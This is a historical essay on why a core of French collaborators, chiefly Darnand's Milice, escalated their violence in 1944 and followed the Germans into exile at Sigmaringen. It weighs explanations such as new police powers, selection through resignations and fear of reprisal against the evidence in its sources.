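# Why some collaborators with Nazi Germany grew more extreme as its defeat neared

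## Who the collaborators were and how their side came to lose

During the Second World War, people in every country Germany occupied worked with the occupier. From late 1942, as Germany began to lose, many of them resigned, hid or changed sides, but a smaller core became more committed. In France, members of this core killed more people in 1944 than before, and several thousand French collaborators fled to Germany as the Allies advanced. A few hundred volunteers from Western Europe were still fighting for Hitler in Berlin in the last days of April 1945. One explanation is that these people had done things their enemies would never forgive. Another is that they still believed in the cause. A third is that comrades, reprisals and dependence on Germany made leaving hard, whatever a person believed.

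### Occupied France

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940. Marshal Philippe Pétain, who had commanded at Verdun in the First World War, formed a government to end the fighting, and it signed an armistice on 22 June. German troops occupied the north and the Atlantic coast. Pétain's government settled in the town of Vichy, in the unoccupied south, and replaced the republic with an authoritarian state. Pierre Laval, a veteran politician, headed the government under Pétain from April 1942.

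In June 1940 an Axis victory appeared probable, if not inevitable, and many French people expected to rebuild their country inside a German Europe, according to *Historical Dictionary of World War II France* (Gordon, 1998). Vichy also had aims of its own. Its "National Revolution", which set out to rid public life of communists, Freemasons and Jews, came out of French politics, and Gordon writes that the Germans did not impose it. Vichy also had some independence, with about two-fifths of the country, a navy second in Europe only to Britain's, and an overseas empire.

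The online encyclopaedia EHNE takes its main distinction between kinds of collaboration from the historian Stanley Hoffmann. In 1968 he separated "state collaboration", which governments practised to keep order and economic life going, from "collaborationism", which individuals chose out of conviction. A collaborator may therefore be a prefect, a policeman or a factory owner who worked with the Germans because of his office, his interests or the pressure on him, whereas a collaborationist worked with them because he wanted their cause to win.

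The distinction between ordinary collaborators and collaborationists was not sharp, as EHNE concedes, and many of the most extreme collaborationists considered themselves patriots. For most of the occupation, Berlin preferred ordinary collaborators. As long as the established elites cooperated and kept order, it had little use for the extremists. That changed after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. German demands grew, the elites gradually drew back, and collaborationists took their places. From December 1943, German pressure brought the collaborationists Joseph Darnand, Philippe Henriot and Marcel Déat into the Vichy government.

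### From the veterans' Legion to the Milice

Darnand's organisation began within the much larger and milder French Legion of Combatants, which Vichy had formed by merging the veterans' associations. The Legion had nearly 1.4 million members in 1941, according to Pôle Jean Moulin's *Les organes de répression de l'Etat français*. In January 1942 it acquired a strong-arm branch, the Service d'ordre légionnaire or SOL, under Darnand, a decorated soldier of both wars who had belonged to several far-right groups. In *Le Service d'ordre légionnaire et la Milice de Toulouse-Pyrénées*, a study of court files from nine south-western departments, Berrardelli (2024) finds only about 3,000 SOL men in a region with 224,000 legionnaires. Nearly a quarter of the SOL men in the files were former officers or NCOs.

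Not all of them wanted Germany to win. Of the 532 whose motives Berrardelli could establish, 163 said they had joined so that they could later fight the Germans. Saying so could have helped them in a French court in 1945, as Berrardelli recognizes, but dozens of witnesses, some of them from the Resistance, supported the claim for the leaders of these groups.

On 30 January 1943 Laval turned the SOL into a separate body, the Milice française. He was its nominal head and Darnand ran it. Cointet's *La Milice française* (2013) describes its purpose as gathering volunteers to defend order against the Resistance. Members swore loyalty to Pétain, though Pôle Jean Moulin judges that their real tie was to Darnand. The armed wing was the Franc-Garde, whose permanent members, the francs-gardes, lived in barracks and drew a wage. Most other miliciens paid a subscription and attended meetings occasionally,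 if at all. The Milice had almost no weapons until the autumn of 1943 and stayed in the southern zone until January 1944.

Several other organisations will matter later:

- The Parti populaire français was the party of Jacques Doriot, a former communist leader who had become a fascist.
- The Rassemblement national populaire was the rival party of Marcel Déat, a former socialist.
- The Legion of French Volunteers against Bolshevism, usually called the LVF, sent Frenchmen to the Eastern Front in German army uniform from 1941. It had nothing to do with the veterans' Legion except the word.
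- The Waffen-SS was the fighting branch of the SS, the Nazi party's own armed corps. It opened to French volunteers in the summer of 1943.

### How many miliciens there were

Estimates of the Milice's size seem to vary widely. Historians often give 25,000 to 30,000 members by 1944, and Azéma, working from archives, gives up to 30,000 in *La milice* (1990). Richard Vinen's *The Unfree French*, as excerpted in Far Outliers' *The Vichy Milice* (2008), puts the figure at about 35,000 by the Liberation. Giolitto's *Histoire de la milice* (1997) gives hardly more than 8,000.

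The low figure counts armed men, while the high ones count all members. Vinen adds that about a quarter of his 35,000 members belonged to the francs-gardes, or some 8,750, and Pôle Jean Moulin gives about 8,000 francs-gardes among 30,000 miliciens. These sources roughly agree on the size of the armed core. Confusion arises when a source treats every member as armed, as EHRI's *French Militia* does in calling the Milice a paramilitary of 30,000 soldiers.

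Even 8,000 is probably too high for the Franc-Garde's full-time members. The force also had volunteers, ordinary members it could call out for an operation. In February 1944 de Gaulle's side counted only 1,687 francs-gardes, and by one estimate the force never exceeded 4,000, including volunteers.

The membership figures are unreliable for a different reason. When the Milice replaced the SOL, it took over the file of every man who had not resigned in writing. Berrardelli found old SOL cards on which someone had crossed out "S.O.L." in pencil and written "Milice". A secretary who handled one department's paperwork told the court that when he asked these men to come in, sign and bring a photograph, nine in ten never answered. He considered only the lists from April 1944 reliable. He was a defendant, but the altered cards support his account.

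Any claim about what "the Milice" did at the end therefore depends on who is counted. Most of the men in barracks could have fought on even if most of the people named on the lists did not.

### The German decline, and who could see it coming

Vichy and the Germans controlled the French press. The BBC broadcast in French every day, and many people listened although Vichy forbade it. The court files contain little direct evidence of what any given milicien read or heard, so what follows is mostly about the information available to them.

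- November 1942. British and American troops landed in Morocco and Algeria on the 8th, and within three days the German army was moving into the southern zone. On the 11th *La Dépêche*, the Toulouse daily, told its readers that German troops were crossing the zone to take up defensive positions on the Mediterranean coast. That made an occupation sound like a troop movement, but anyone in the south could look out of the window. By the end of the month the French crews had scuttled the fleet at Toulon and Vichy had lost its army and North Africa.
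- February 1943. The last German troops at Stalingrad surrendered on the 2nd, three days after Laval founded the Milice. The German government announced the loss itself and declared days of mourning, so no reader needed the BBC to learn of it.
- May 1943. The Axis armies in Tunisia surrendered. Vichy honoured the SOL men who had served there, and their chief, Pierre Lacomme, toured the large cities lecturing about them, with wide press coverage. An attentive reader could work out why he was back in France.
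- July to October 1943. The Allies landed in Sicily, Mussolini fell, Italy changed sides and Corsica was free. In south-eastern France, German soldiers replaced the Italian garrisons in full view of the population.
- June 1944. The Allies landed in Normandy on the 6th. Pétain and Laval spoke about it on the radio the same day.
- August 1944. A second Allied army landed in Provence on the 15th, and Paris was free on the 25th. Most collaborationists who were still with the Germans by then were on the road east or about to be.
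- December 1944 and January 1945. Germany attacked in the Ardennes, its last large offensive in the west, and failed. For a few weeks a hopeful person had something to point to. By the end of January the Soviet army was on the Oder, less than 100 kilometres from Berlin.
- March to May 1945. The western Allies crossed the Rhine in strength in March. Hitler killed himself on 30 April, the Berlin garrison surrendered on 2 May, and Germany capitulated on the 8th.

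Collaborationist propagandists took the danger of an invasion seriously well before the Normandy landings. Audiat's *La Milice et la Waffen S.S* describes a press and radio campaign, running from the summer of 1943 until the day of the landings, that called on Frenchmen to join the SS. One theme was that they should stand with the Germans against a coming invasion, which would probably not free them and would certainly make their lives worse. A man who answered that appeal knew that an invasion was likely, though propagandists could still promise him that it would fail.

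Miliciens also had a fair idea of what defeat would mean for them personally. Berrardelli, citing Cointet, reports that the BBC repeated daily "Miliciens, assassins, fusillés de demain" (militiamen, murderers, the men who will face the firing squad tomorrow). Giolitto describes the Milice as convinced that a German defeat would produce a communist France in a Europe under Moscow. People with that fear had at least thought about losing. Ignorance of how the war was going may explain why some stayed through 1943, but it is a much less plausible explanation for anyone still there in August 1944.

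### The puzzle, and four ways to respond

Suppose people side with whoever they expect to win. Let *p* be the chance of a German victory, *R* the reward for having backed Germany if it wins, and *C* the punishment if it loses. The expected value of staying on Germany's side is then *pR* − (1 − *p*)*C*. If *R* and *C* are equal, a fall in *p* from 0.9 to 0.1 turns a large expected gain into an equally large expected loss. Supporters would then leave as the news got worse, the most cautious first, and hardly anyone would be left at the end.

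Much of the history fits. The elites drew back, according to EHNE, and resignations from the SOL and the Milice came in waves. But the sum assumes that a person who leaves escapes *C*, and a man whose victims know his name may not. It also ignores immediate rewards that don't depend on who wins. Berrardelli's files contain 1,560 people who joined the Milice between March 1943 and August 1944, when Germany was already losing. Almost half were under thirty, and the main attraction for the young was exemption from compulsory labour in Germany. Vinen, in the passage at Far Outliers, adds that a franc-garde could earn 2,500 francs a month when a factory worker earned 1,300.

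People whose side is losing can do four things, and French collaborators did all of them.

Exit means leaving one's own side without joining the other. Pierre Lalanne, a pharmacist in the Lot-et-Garonne, resigned from the SOL after the Germans entered the southern zone in November 1942. In his resignation letter, he wrote that he could not accept the risk of one day defending French soil beside an invader he would rather have driven out.

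Defection means going over to the enemy. Brigadier General Maurice Foucault had helped to build the SOL in the Tarn, but he left it by November 1942 and then worked in secret with General Delestraint of the Resistance. He is a slightly awkward example because he had wanted to fight the Germans all along and had only stopped believing that the SOL was the way to do it.

Staying means remaining without doing more than before, and it need not be a sign of loyalty. André Bégué, an SOL member from the Haute-Garonne, signed a collective resignation in November 1942, but the departmental chiefs refused to accept group resignations, and he did not get out until June 1943. Dozens of others kept their membership but stopped taking part.

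Escalating means doing more for the losing side, or doing worse things for it, as its prospects shrink. Darnand took a commission in the SS in August 1943, about two weeks after Mussolini's fall. By January 1944 he was in charge of maintaining order for the whole Vichy state, and the Milice's worst killings followed. Yet according to Vinen, just before joining the SS he seems to have talked about going over to the Free French, and he never entirely gave up his anti-German nationalism. His actions had become far more extreme by 1944, but it is much less clear that his beliefs had.

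## The Milice's violence in 1944

### Darnand takes over the police

In November 1943 Pétain tried to broadcast a speech that would have let the old parliament choose his successor. The Germans blocked the broadcast and demanded ministers they could trust. Darnand was one of the men they wanted. He was appointed secretary general for the maintenance of order at the end of December, with effect from 1 January 1944, so sources differ on the month.

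Darnand replaced René Bousquet, a career official who had run the French police since 1942 and had worked closely with Karl Oberg, the head of the SS and German police in France. Darnand now controlled the national police, the gendarmerie, the mobile guard, the Paris Prefecture of Police, the prison service and the fire services, according to *Selbstschutzpolizei*, an article by the historian Thomas Fontaine for Chemins de mémoire. Fontaine writes that the Germans chose Darnand because an Allied landing could come at any time and they had lost confidence in Pétain.

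By the high estimate, Darnand had about 8,000 francs-gardes of his own. According to Pôle Jean Moulin's figures, he could now also give orders to about 12,500 men of the Groupes mobiles de réserve (GMR), Vichy's mobile riot police, and about 20,000 gendarmes. He put miliciens into several key posts. In the spring the Milice took control of the Renseignements généraux, the police branch which had reported on public opinion, and used its files to hunt people. On 14 June, eight days after the Normandy landings, Darnand became secretary of state for the interior.

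When the Milice moved into the northern zone that month, it put its Paris headquarters in the Communist Party's former offices, a barracks in the Lycée Louis-le-Grand, and an officers' school in the synagogue at Auteuil.

Darnand had authority over all these men, but not all of them obeyed. He pressed the gendarmes to do more against the maquis, the armed Resistance bands in the countryside. Some GMR men and gendarmes served in firing squads, while others joined the bands they had orders to hunt.

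### The courts martial

A law of 20 January 1944 allowed Darnand to set up courts martial for people whom the police had caught armed, in the act of killing or trying to kill. Darnand's administration chose the three judges, whose names stayed secret. The prisoner had no defence lawyer and could not appeal. If the judges thought the case was proved, the only sentence was death, and a firing squad shot the prisoner at once. Otherwise, they passed the file to an ordinary prosecutor.

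The Lyon court sat from 2 February to 4 August 1944, according to *La Milice et les cours martiales* (Douzou and Sansico, 2001). It opened thirteen days after the law and four months before the landings, and stopped about a month before the Allies reached the city. Usual estimates put the number of people these courts had shot across the country at around 200, a figure better treated as an order of magnitude than as a count. *La justice du pire* (Sansico, 2003) classes the deaths as summary executions, which seems right because the procedure allowed only one sentence and nobody could argue against it.

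Alain Bancaud, a specialist on the French judiciary, counts ten kinds of exceptional court under Vichy, more than any other regime had created, although a few hardly ever sat. From August 1941, Vichy attached special sections to the courts of appeal to punish communists and, later, armed groups in general. But by 1943 their judges had become unreliable because the Resistance was threatening them with reprisals. According to Pôle Jean Moulin, some reduced the charges or gave sentences below the legal minimum, and a few destroyed evidence or acquitted defendants. In the autumn of 1943 judges asked the government to take such cases away from them altogether, and the cases went to the courts martial.

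These judges acted much as one would expect of people who thought Germany might lose. Their caution saved some prisoners, but it also left others to be tried by men who had no such caution. French justice became more murderous in early 1944 partly because its more careful judges had stepped aside. This is an example of selection, in which a group changes character because members leave or join, even though no individual member changes.

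The government kept issuing laws on exceptional courts. EHRI's archive entry *cote C n° 354 à 362 lois des 20 janvier, 11 février* lists laws from 11 February, 14 May and 10 June, and EHRI's *Cours martiales et tribunaux du Maintien de l'ordre* lists another from 15 June, the day after Darnand's promotion.

### Glières

The largest Milice operation took place in Haute-Savoie, near the Swiss border. By March 1944 about 450 maquisards had gathered on the plateau of Glières, where British aircraft dropped weapons to them. Vichy had kept the area surrounded with police, gendarmes and miliciens since the end of January. The maquis commander, Lieutenant Tom Morel, had an understanding with some officers of the Garde, the southern zone's mobile gendarmerie, not to fire on each other. He had no such understanding with the GMR, Vichy's paramilitary police, and died in an attack on one of its units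 on the night of 9 March.

The francs-gardes attacked the plateau on 20 March and failed. German mountain troops took over and attacked with artillery and aircraft on the 26th. That night the maquisards' new commander ordered them to disperse. More than a hundred maquisards died in all, most of them in the following days, when Germans and miliciens caught them as they came down from the plateau.

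Even with German weapons, the Milice could not beat a few hundred lightly armed men in the mountains. It was far more dangerous afterwards, because its members spoke the local dialect, knew the valleys and often knew the families, so they could pick out a fugitive whom a German soldier would have let pass. On 13 April Darnand signed a note on how the German police and the Milice were to work together (catalogued in EHRI's *Collaboration de la police allemande et de la Milice française*). By then cooperation in the field was routine.

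### The best-known killings

Six cases account for most of the Milice's later reputation. In three of them it remains unclear who gave the order.

| Date in 1944 | Place | Victims | Who gave the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Near Lyon | Victor Basch and his wife Hélène, both about 80 | Joseph Lécussan, regional head of the Milice, who took part; some accounts name Paul Touvier |
| 20 June | Woods near Vichy | Jean Zay, former education minister | Darnand's staff arranged the transfer from prison; the order to kill is uncertain |
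| 29 June | Rillieux-la-Pape, near Lyon | Seven Jewish prisoners | Touvier, a Milice intelligence chief |
| 7 July | Forest of Fontainebleau | Georges Mandel, former interior minister | Uncertain |
| 14–15 July | La Santé prison, Paris | 34 prisoners | Milice chiefs in Paris, in part through a court martial |
| 24 July to 8 August | Guerry, near Bourges | 36 Jews | Friedrich Merdsche of the German security police, after arrests in which the Milice took part |

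Victor Basch, a Jewish philosopher and the president of the League of the Rights of Man, was murdered more than five months before résistants in Milice uniform shot Philippe Henriot, Vichy's propaganda minister, in Paris on 28 June. Some summaries wrongly present Basch's murder as revenge for Henriot's death. His killers did claim to be retaliating for the murder of a "national", meaning someone on their own side, but Basch had nothing to do with any such murder. They made the claim on a placard they left on his body, where they also announced terror against terror and wrote that the Jew always pays.

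Jean Zay, who had been in a Vichy prison since 1940, also died before Henriot. Three miliciens arrived at the prison in Riom with transfer papers, drove him away and shot him in a wood.

The Rillieux killings are the clearest reprisal for Henriot's assassination, since they came the next morning. Touvier later claimed that the Germans had demanded many more victims and that he had talked the number down to seven. Even if that were true, he chose which seven to kill, and he spared an eighth prisoner, a member of the Resistance who was not Jewish.

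Mandel had wanted France to fight on in 1940, and the Germans had held him in Buchenwald. They sent him back in early July and handed him to the Milice. A milicien called Jean Mansuy shot him on the road a few days later. Henriot's death may have influenced the timing, but the German ambassador had proposed before then that Vichy execute Mandel in return for the executions of Vichy supporters in Algiers, where de Gaulle's side was already holding trials.

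The prisoners who mutinied at La Santé on 14 July were mostly ordinary criminals. The Milice suppressed the mutiny, a court martial sat inside the prison, and a firing squad shot 28 men, by the usual count. The rest of the 34 dead were killed during the suppression. Few of the dead had any connection with the Resistance, so their deaths are hard to explain as part of its struggle with the Milice. By then, the Milice seems to have had no way of restoring order except killing.

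### Saint-Amand-Montrond, June to August 1944

The murders at Guerry came at the end of a series of reprisals that began in Saint-Amand-Montrond, a town in central France. The critic Tzvetan Todorov reconstructed the events in his book *A French Tragedy*.

On 6 June, when they heard of the landings, the local Resistance groups rose and took the town, expecting the Allies to arrive soon and a general uprising to begin at once. They decided to withdraw when they realized that the Allies were far away and that little local support was coming (Kirkus Reviews, 1996). They took eight militiamen and several women with them as prisoners, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *A French Tragedy*. One of the women was Simone Bout de l'An, whose husband Francis was secretary general of the Milice and therefore one of Darnand's closest subordinates.

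The maquis had therefore provoked the enemy and then left the inhabitants to face him. On 8 June firing squads shot a number of townspeople in the centre. TracesOfWar's *Memorial Executions Saint-Amand-Montrond* describes the memorial that now marks the spot. Bout de l'An then threatened to start shooting friends and relatives of the résistants unless he got back his wife and the other women. Local civilian leaders mediated, and after long negotiations the maquis released the women.

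Up to this point, both sides had shown restraint. Each held people the other wanted alive, and both gained by making a deal. But the maquis still had the male prisoners. In July German troops swept the Creuse, the neighbouring department where the group was hiding. The prisoners slowed the group down, and freeing them would have given away its position. Its leader, Georges Chaillaud, a 27-year-old draughtsman, had the miliciens hanged.

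On 21 July miliciens under Joseph Lécussan, who had led the killing of the Basches, joined the Gestapo in arresting some 70 Jews in and around Saint-Amand. Most came from Alsace and Lorraine and had lived around Saint-Amand in relative safety since 1939. German and French agents of the security police in Bourges took 36 of them to an abandoned farm at Guerry, threw them into the wells and dropped stones on them. Most of the men died on 24 July and the women on 8 August. One man, Charles Krameisen, escaped, and his testimony led investigators to the bodies in October.

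Publishers Weekly puts the number of dead at nearly 70, which seems to confuse the number of people arrested with the number murdered. *La tragédie des puits de Guerry durant l'été 1944* (2025), Loire Valley France's notice of a talk by a local historian, gives 36, as do other accounts.

The order of the last two events is a more serious problem. Publishers Weekly says Lécussan took revenge on the Jews after the maquis killed its prisoners, which would mean the hangings happened before 21 July. Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Georges CHAILLAUD* (2008) estimates that they happened on 24 July, three days too late. Other accounts put them at about 20 July, but that would have given Lécussan only about a day to learn what a hunted band had done in another department. Kirkus says instead that the militiamen took the 70 Jews hostage and threatened to massacre them unless the maquis gave up its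 prisoners. That could fit the later date, but Kirkus may also have confused the townspeople whom Bout de l'An threatened in June with the Jews whom Lécussan arrested in July.

So the revenge story is plausible but not established. It also doesn't explain the choice of victims. Bout de l'An had threatened the families of résistants, which was cruel but at least put pressure on the people holding his wife. The Jews of Saint-Amand had no influence over Chaillaud. Lécussan had murdered an elderly Jewish couple in January, when there was no hostage crisis, so he was already willing to kill Jews before the hangings. That summer he had an occasion, and a German police office in Bourges that was ready to do the killing.

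Responsibility is hard to assign for the same reason. Partisan Review (2000) traces the massacre to Bout de l'An, a former leftist who had become a committed fascist. Publishers Weekly blames Lécussan. A German gave the order at Guerry. Each of the three men may be partly responsible. The maquis's decisions in June and July also helped bring on the violence, but that does not make its members responsible for the murder of people they had never threatened.

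### New weapons or the approach of defeat

The Milice killed more people in 1944 than in 1943, but this does not by itself show that its members killed more because their side was losing. For most of 1943 the Milice had almost no weapons and no police powers, so it could not have fought at Glières or run a court martial, whatever its members wanted.

There seems to be no agreed monthly count of the Milice's victims. The six cases in the table give 2 deaths in January and 79 between 20 June and 8 August, but they are a poor sample. People remember cases with famous victims or later trials, and the table leaves out Glières and most of the courts martial, which would add considerably to the totals for February, March and April. Still, the killing began in earnest at the start of the year, and the worst single cases came after the landings.

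There is a strong case that much of the early rise in the Milice's violence came from new means, and one of the most important was impunity. In December 1943 a milicien murdered Maurice Sarraut, the owner of *La Dépêche* in Toulouse. Bousquet's police arrested several miliciens for it. A few weeks later Darnand replaced Bousquet, and the suspects went free. Someone willing to commit such a murder in December was probably just as willing in January, but had much less to fear from the police.

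Other collaborationists behaved in the same way once they had arms. The German police created a small auxiliary force, the Selbstschutzpolizei or "self-protection police", from members of the collaborationist parties. According to Chemins de mémoire, these parties had been asking for a fighting role for months. In November 1943 the Germans planned to give the recruits automatic weapons, which they had until then refused even to the French police. Equipment was short, and the first units had only about fifteen men each, under a German officer. But the unit that reached Rennes on 9 May 1944 was in action four days later, and before the Allied landings in June it had arrested about sixty people who were resisting forced labour.

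French policemen who already had the means acted before Germany started losing. The special brigades of the Paris police worked with the German police from the summer of 1941 and used torture. According to Pôle Jean Moulin, they arrested nearly 3,200 people over three years and handed most of them over to the Germans. Trains carried about 42,000 Jews from France to the camps in 1942, compared with about 15,000 in 1944, and regular French police made many of the 1942 arrests. By that measure, French collaboration was at its worst in 1942, when collaborators had most reason to expect a German victory. The Milice's growing violence therefore does not show that collaboration as a whole became more violent.

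The Milice's new means explain its violence less well after the landings of 6 June. The killing of Jean Zay is the best test of this explanation. Vichy had held him for almost four years, and Darnand had controlled the prisons since January. The Milice could have killed Zay in February, but it killed him two weeks after the landings. The Jews of Saint-Amand had also been within its reach for months. Georges Mandel's killing can't test the explanation, because the Germans handed him over only in July.

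German violence against French civilians also rose sharply in June 1944, although the German army had had all the weapons and powers it wanted since 1940. The SS division Das Reich hanged 99 men at Tulle on 9 June and killed more than 600 people at Oradour the next day. The comparison with the Milice is imperfect, since the division had come from the Eastern Front that spring and brought its methods with it. Still, new weapons cannot explain why two forces with such different histories became more violent in the same month.

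However, the landings made defeat much more likely and also set off risings like the one at Saint-Amand, in which résistants captured and killed miliciens. The dates therefore can't show whether a man who became more brutal in June was reacting to the prospect of losing or to being shot at.

The Milice's membership was also changing. Berrardelli dates one wave of resignations in the south-west, over the repression of French people, to January through April 1944, and another to the summer, when the Milice called up its part-time volunteers. If those who objected to the killing left in the spring, the Milice of June would have been harsher on average even if no remaining member had hardened. The same kind of selection had left the courts without careful judges. It probably explains much of why the Milice grew harsher, though nobody has measured how much.

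The violence of 1944 developed over time, and a lack of guns was not all that had prevented it earlier. The SOL had contained many men who would never have served on a court martial. Bancaud objects to histories of Vichy that treat the courts martial as if they had been present from the regime's beginnings.

The two explanations also overlap. Germany refused to arm French collaborationists while it felt secure. It armed them, and put their chief in charge of the police, because it expected an invasion and could no longer count on Pétain. The approach of defeat therefore made the Milice more violent through Germany's decisions, and would have done so even if no milicien had thought about who would win. Those decisions seem to explain most of the rise in violence up to the spring. They do not fully explain the violence after 6 June, and Zay's murder in particular is hard to explain by them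 alone.

### Pétain's letter

On 6 August 1944, as American troops pushed east out of Normandy and Brittany, Pétain complained in writing about the Milice's excesses, including torture and the handing over of French prisoners to the German police. These abuses were not new. The Milice had killed the Basches seven months earlier, and the courts martial had been sitting in public buildings since February under a government he headed.

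Darnand reportedly replied that Pétain had complimented and encouraged him for four years, and was calling him a stain on the history of France only now that the Americans were at the gates of Paris. He added that Pétain might have said so earlier. Someone may have polished the reply afterwards, since the Americans were still roughly 200 kilometres from Paris on 6 August. But Darnand was right that the criticism came late. Pétain was preparing a defence, which he could do because he had left the killing to others, while Darnand had signed the orders and did not try to deny them.

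## The exiles at Sigmaringen

Eleven days after Pétain's letter, Berlin ordered Otto Abetz, its ambassador in Paris, to move the French government to Belfort, near the German border, whether or not it agreed. In September the Germans moved it to Sigmaringen, a small town on the Danube, and housed it in a castle of the Hohenzollern princes. Thousands of other French people crossed into Germany around the same time. The standard history of their exile is Rousso's *Un Château en Allemagne* (1980).

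Only some of the exiles at Sigmaringen were still working for a German victory. Many others had fled for their safety, and the Germans had brought some by force.

### The flight

Darnand's staff had been planning a retreat since June, but the landing in Provence on 15 August caught the Milice of the south-west unprepared. Its convoy left Toulouse three days later. Berrardelli estimates that nearly 2,000 people in the region still belonged to the Milice that month. He traced 533 people in the convoy, of whom 171 slipped away during the journey, many of them at Montpellier and Lyon. The other 362 reached Germany. Court files miss many members, so the true number was probably higher, but most of the region's miliciens seem not to have gone to Germany.

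Darnand had ordered the families to go to Lyon first, so that the men would have a reason to follow. The train carrying the Toulouse families got no further than Moux, in the Aude, where the Red Cross took charge of 150 to 200 women and children. At the end of August, a firing squad executed sixteen miliciens who had refused to leave their families. At Bordeaux, the commander told the miliciens from Pau that he had no room for their wives and children. Of the roughly 150 people who had come from Pau, fewer than fifty went on.

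For many of these men, the decision to go depended on where their families were. Berrardelli thinks they fled because they feared revenge from the population. That would explain why some brought their parents, which men who only wanted to keep fighting would have had little reason to do.

In the second half of August, the Germans themselves evacuated 2,427 relatives of collaborationists through Dijon. The main body of the Milice spent two weeks at Schirmeck, a concentration camp in Alsace that the Germans had emptied of prisoners to make room for it. On 22 September, nearly 5,000 men, women and children crossed the Rhine. The Toulouse men were dismayed to hear they were leaving France. The Milice's new base was Ulm, where about 3,500 francs-gardes continued military training. HistoryNet reports 10,000 militiamen at Ulm, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly 5,000 people who crossed.

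### The ministers who refused to govern

As the Allies advanced in August, Pétain and Laval had tried to make contact with the Resistance, de Gaulle and the Allies. Becker, in *Die Trikolore vor Schloß Sigmaringen*, explains this as an attempt to survive politically and to spare France a civil war. Once the Germans had moved them, both men declared themselves prisoners and stopped governing, but they refused to resign.

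Several ministers did the same, and people called them the "sleeping" ministers. Pétain read books from the princes' library, went to Mass and took drives in the country. Laval spent part of most mornings preparing his defence for a trial in France. The two men detested each other, and according to Rousso, Pétain pretended not to see Laval when they passed in the courtyard.

Neither man was a collaborator who grew more committed as defeat approached. German officials had put them in Germany, and they acted that winter with a possible trial in France in mind. They also lost little by refusing. Pétain had the best apartment in the castle and six times the normal ration, while most of the French in the town below lived on potatoes and cabbage.

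### The government commission

The Germans still wanted a French government, so they set up a substitute, the Governmental Commission for the Defence of National Interests. Its president was Fernand de Brinon, who had represented Vichy to the Germans in occupied Paris. Déat was responsible for French workers in Germany and General Eugène Bridoux for prisoners of war. Jean Luchaire, a newspaper owner, ran propaganda. Darnand was in charge of the Milice, the LVF and the French Waffen-SS.

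The commission had many of the outward signs of a state. Germany declared the castle extraterritorial, and miliciens in blue uniforms guarded the gate under a French flag. Germany and Japan had embassies in the town, and Mussolini's rump republic in northern Italy sent a consul. A daily newspaper, *La France*, published 134 issues between 26 October 1944 and 21 April 1945.

But the commission governed no territory, and Brinon joked that Darnand was minister of the interior with "no interior and no affairs". Hardly anyone recognized the commission. Brinon obtained a statement from Pétain that he did not object to Brinon's work for imprisoned French civilians, then presented it as an endorsement of his government. Pétain was furious and forbade Brinon to use his name. Some two million French prisoners of war and workers were in Germany, and Becker writes that the commission could not win acceptance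 from them or even from the collaborators there.

The joke was slightly unfair, because Darnand controlled several thousand men and the SS wanted them. This probably made him the only member with much bargaining power. His miliciens could also impose their authority on other French people in Germany. In October they occupied the Vienna office of the French delegation that looked after French workers, and put their own men in charge.

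Luchaire's radio station was called *Ici la France* ("This is France"), although it broadcast from Germany. According to Radio TSF's *This Is France !*, it had a staff of about 80 and used a powerful transmitter at Mühlacker for an hour and a half each evening. It played a lot of recorded music, including Berlioz, between news bulletins that promised wonder weapons and emphasised any bad news from France. From 7 November the Milice had its own 15-minute slot on most days. Few people listened, and many of those who knew of the station mocked it.

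Becker dates the first broadcast to 9 November, but Radio TSF describes an opening programme on 1 November, which fits better with the start of the Milice's slot. The date of the last broadcast is also uncertain. Radio TSF gives 2 March 1945, but a reader of the site found programmes in the French monitoring reports up to 22 March.

Luchaire said at his trial that he had more than 200 people working for him when 15 would have been enough. He may have been playing down his importance. But if he was right, most of these jobs did very little for Germany and may have existed mainly to keep refugees fed and occupied. Working on the propaganda staff is therefore weak evidence that someone still hoped to win.

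### How many people lived there

Estimates of the colony's size range from about 1,000 to about 6,000. The lowest figure is for people who arrived in early September. HistoryNet gives 2,000 French people by the end of that month, in a town of 5,000. The highest estimate includes soldiers, French SS men, prisoners of war and forced labourers, many of whom had not chosen to be in Germany.

None of these figures covers all the exiles. Most of the Milice was at Ulm or working elsewhere, and the families were scattered across Germany. One camp at Siessen held more than 1,200 women and children from Milice families. "Sigmaringen" has become a name for all of them largely because the novelist Louis-Ferdinand Céline worked there as a doctor and later wrote a grotesque and very funny book about it. Rousso said on French television in 1996 that without Céline nobody would talk about Sigmaringen. Céline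 said he had written the book because he needed money, so it is not the best guide to what the exiles thought they were doing.

### Doriot's committee

Jacques Doriot refused to join the commission. He had his own party, the Parti populaire français, and his own German patrons. In the autumn he settled on Mainau, an island in Lake Constance. There the Reich Security Main Office, which ran the German secret police, proposed that he form a committee to unite all French collaborationists and organize resistance to de Gaulle inside France.

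Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, also favoured Doriot but hoped to get Pétain's endorsement for him. Becker suspects this was why Ribbentrop had Pétain's doctor and adviser, Bernard Ménétrel, arrested on 23 November. According to HistoryNet, however, Brinon was responsible for the arrest. The arrest did not persuade Pétain to endorse anyone.

Doriot announced his Liberation Committee on 6 January 1945, according to Becker, though HistoryNet dates its creation to February. He used a station called Radio Patrie to urge French people to fight beside Hitler for a united Europe without communists or Jews. By then the Ardennes offensive was failing. He also planned to recruit the French prisoners of war in Germany for a reconquest of France, by force if necessary.

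Brinon's commission could do little to stop Doriot, and the two sides arranged to meet at Sigmaringen on 22 February to agree on a common front. On the way there, aircraft, almost certainly Allied, strafed Doriot's car and killed him. The German authorities had just spent months promoting him, which counts against the rumour, repeated in some histories, that the Gestapo arranged the attack.

Of all the exiles, Doriot comes closest to the pattern of growing commitment under defeat. But he was also competing to lead France, and his rivals worked nearly as hard against him as against de Gaulle. Déat and Brinon agreed on little except that Doriot must not win. Ambition may therefore explain some of his persistence, particularly since Germany was his only remaining patron, even though it was losing.

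### The white maquis

The collaborationist parties also tried to copy the Resistance. They trained agents to return to France, collect intelligence, commit sabotage and form armed bands, which became known as the white maquis. Doriot's party, the most active, had hundreds of men trained in espionage and about a thousand caches of sabotage equipment.

The Milice ran its own schools under the name Organisation technique. Berrardelli estimates that 300 to 400 miliciens passed through them and that 80 parachuted into France, where the authorities caught most of them within days. The publisher of Pigoreau's *Maquis blancs* (2022) refers to hundreds of men and women infiltrated into the country. These figures need not conflict, since Pigoreau also covers Doriot's party and other groups, as well as people who crossed by land.

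There seems to be little sign that the white maquis achieved much. In October 1944 a band of miliciens unsuccessfully attacked a camp for German prisoners in the Ariège, near the Spanish border. Reports also circulated that autumn that German aircraft were supplying several hundred men in the forests of the Haute-Garonne, but Berrardelli considers a group of that size highly improbable.

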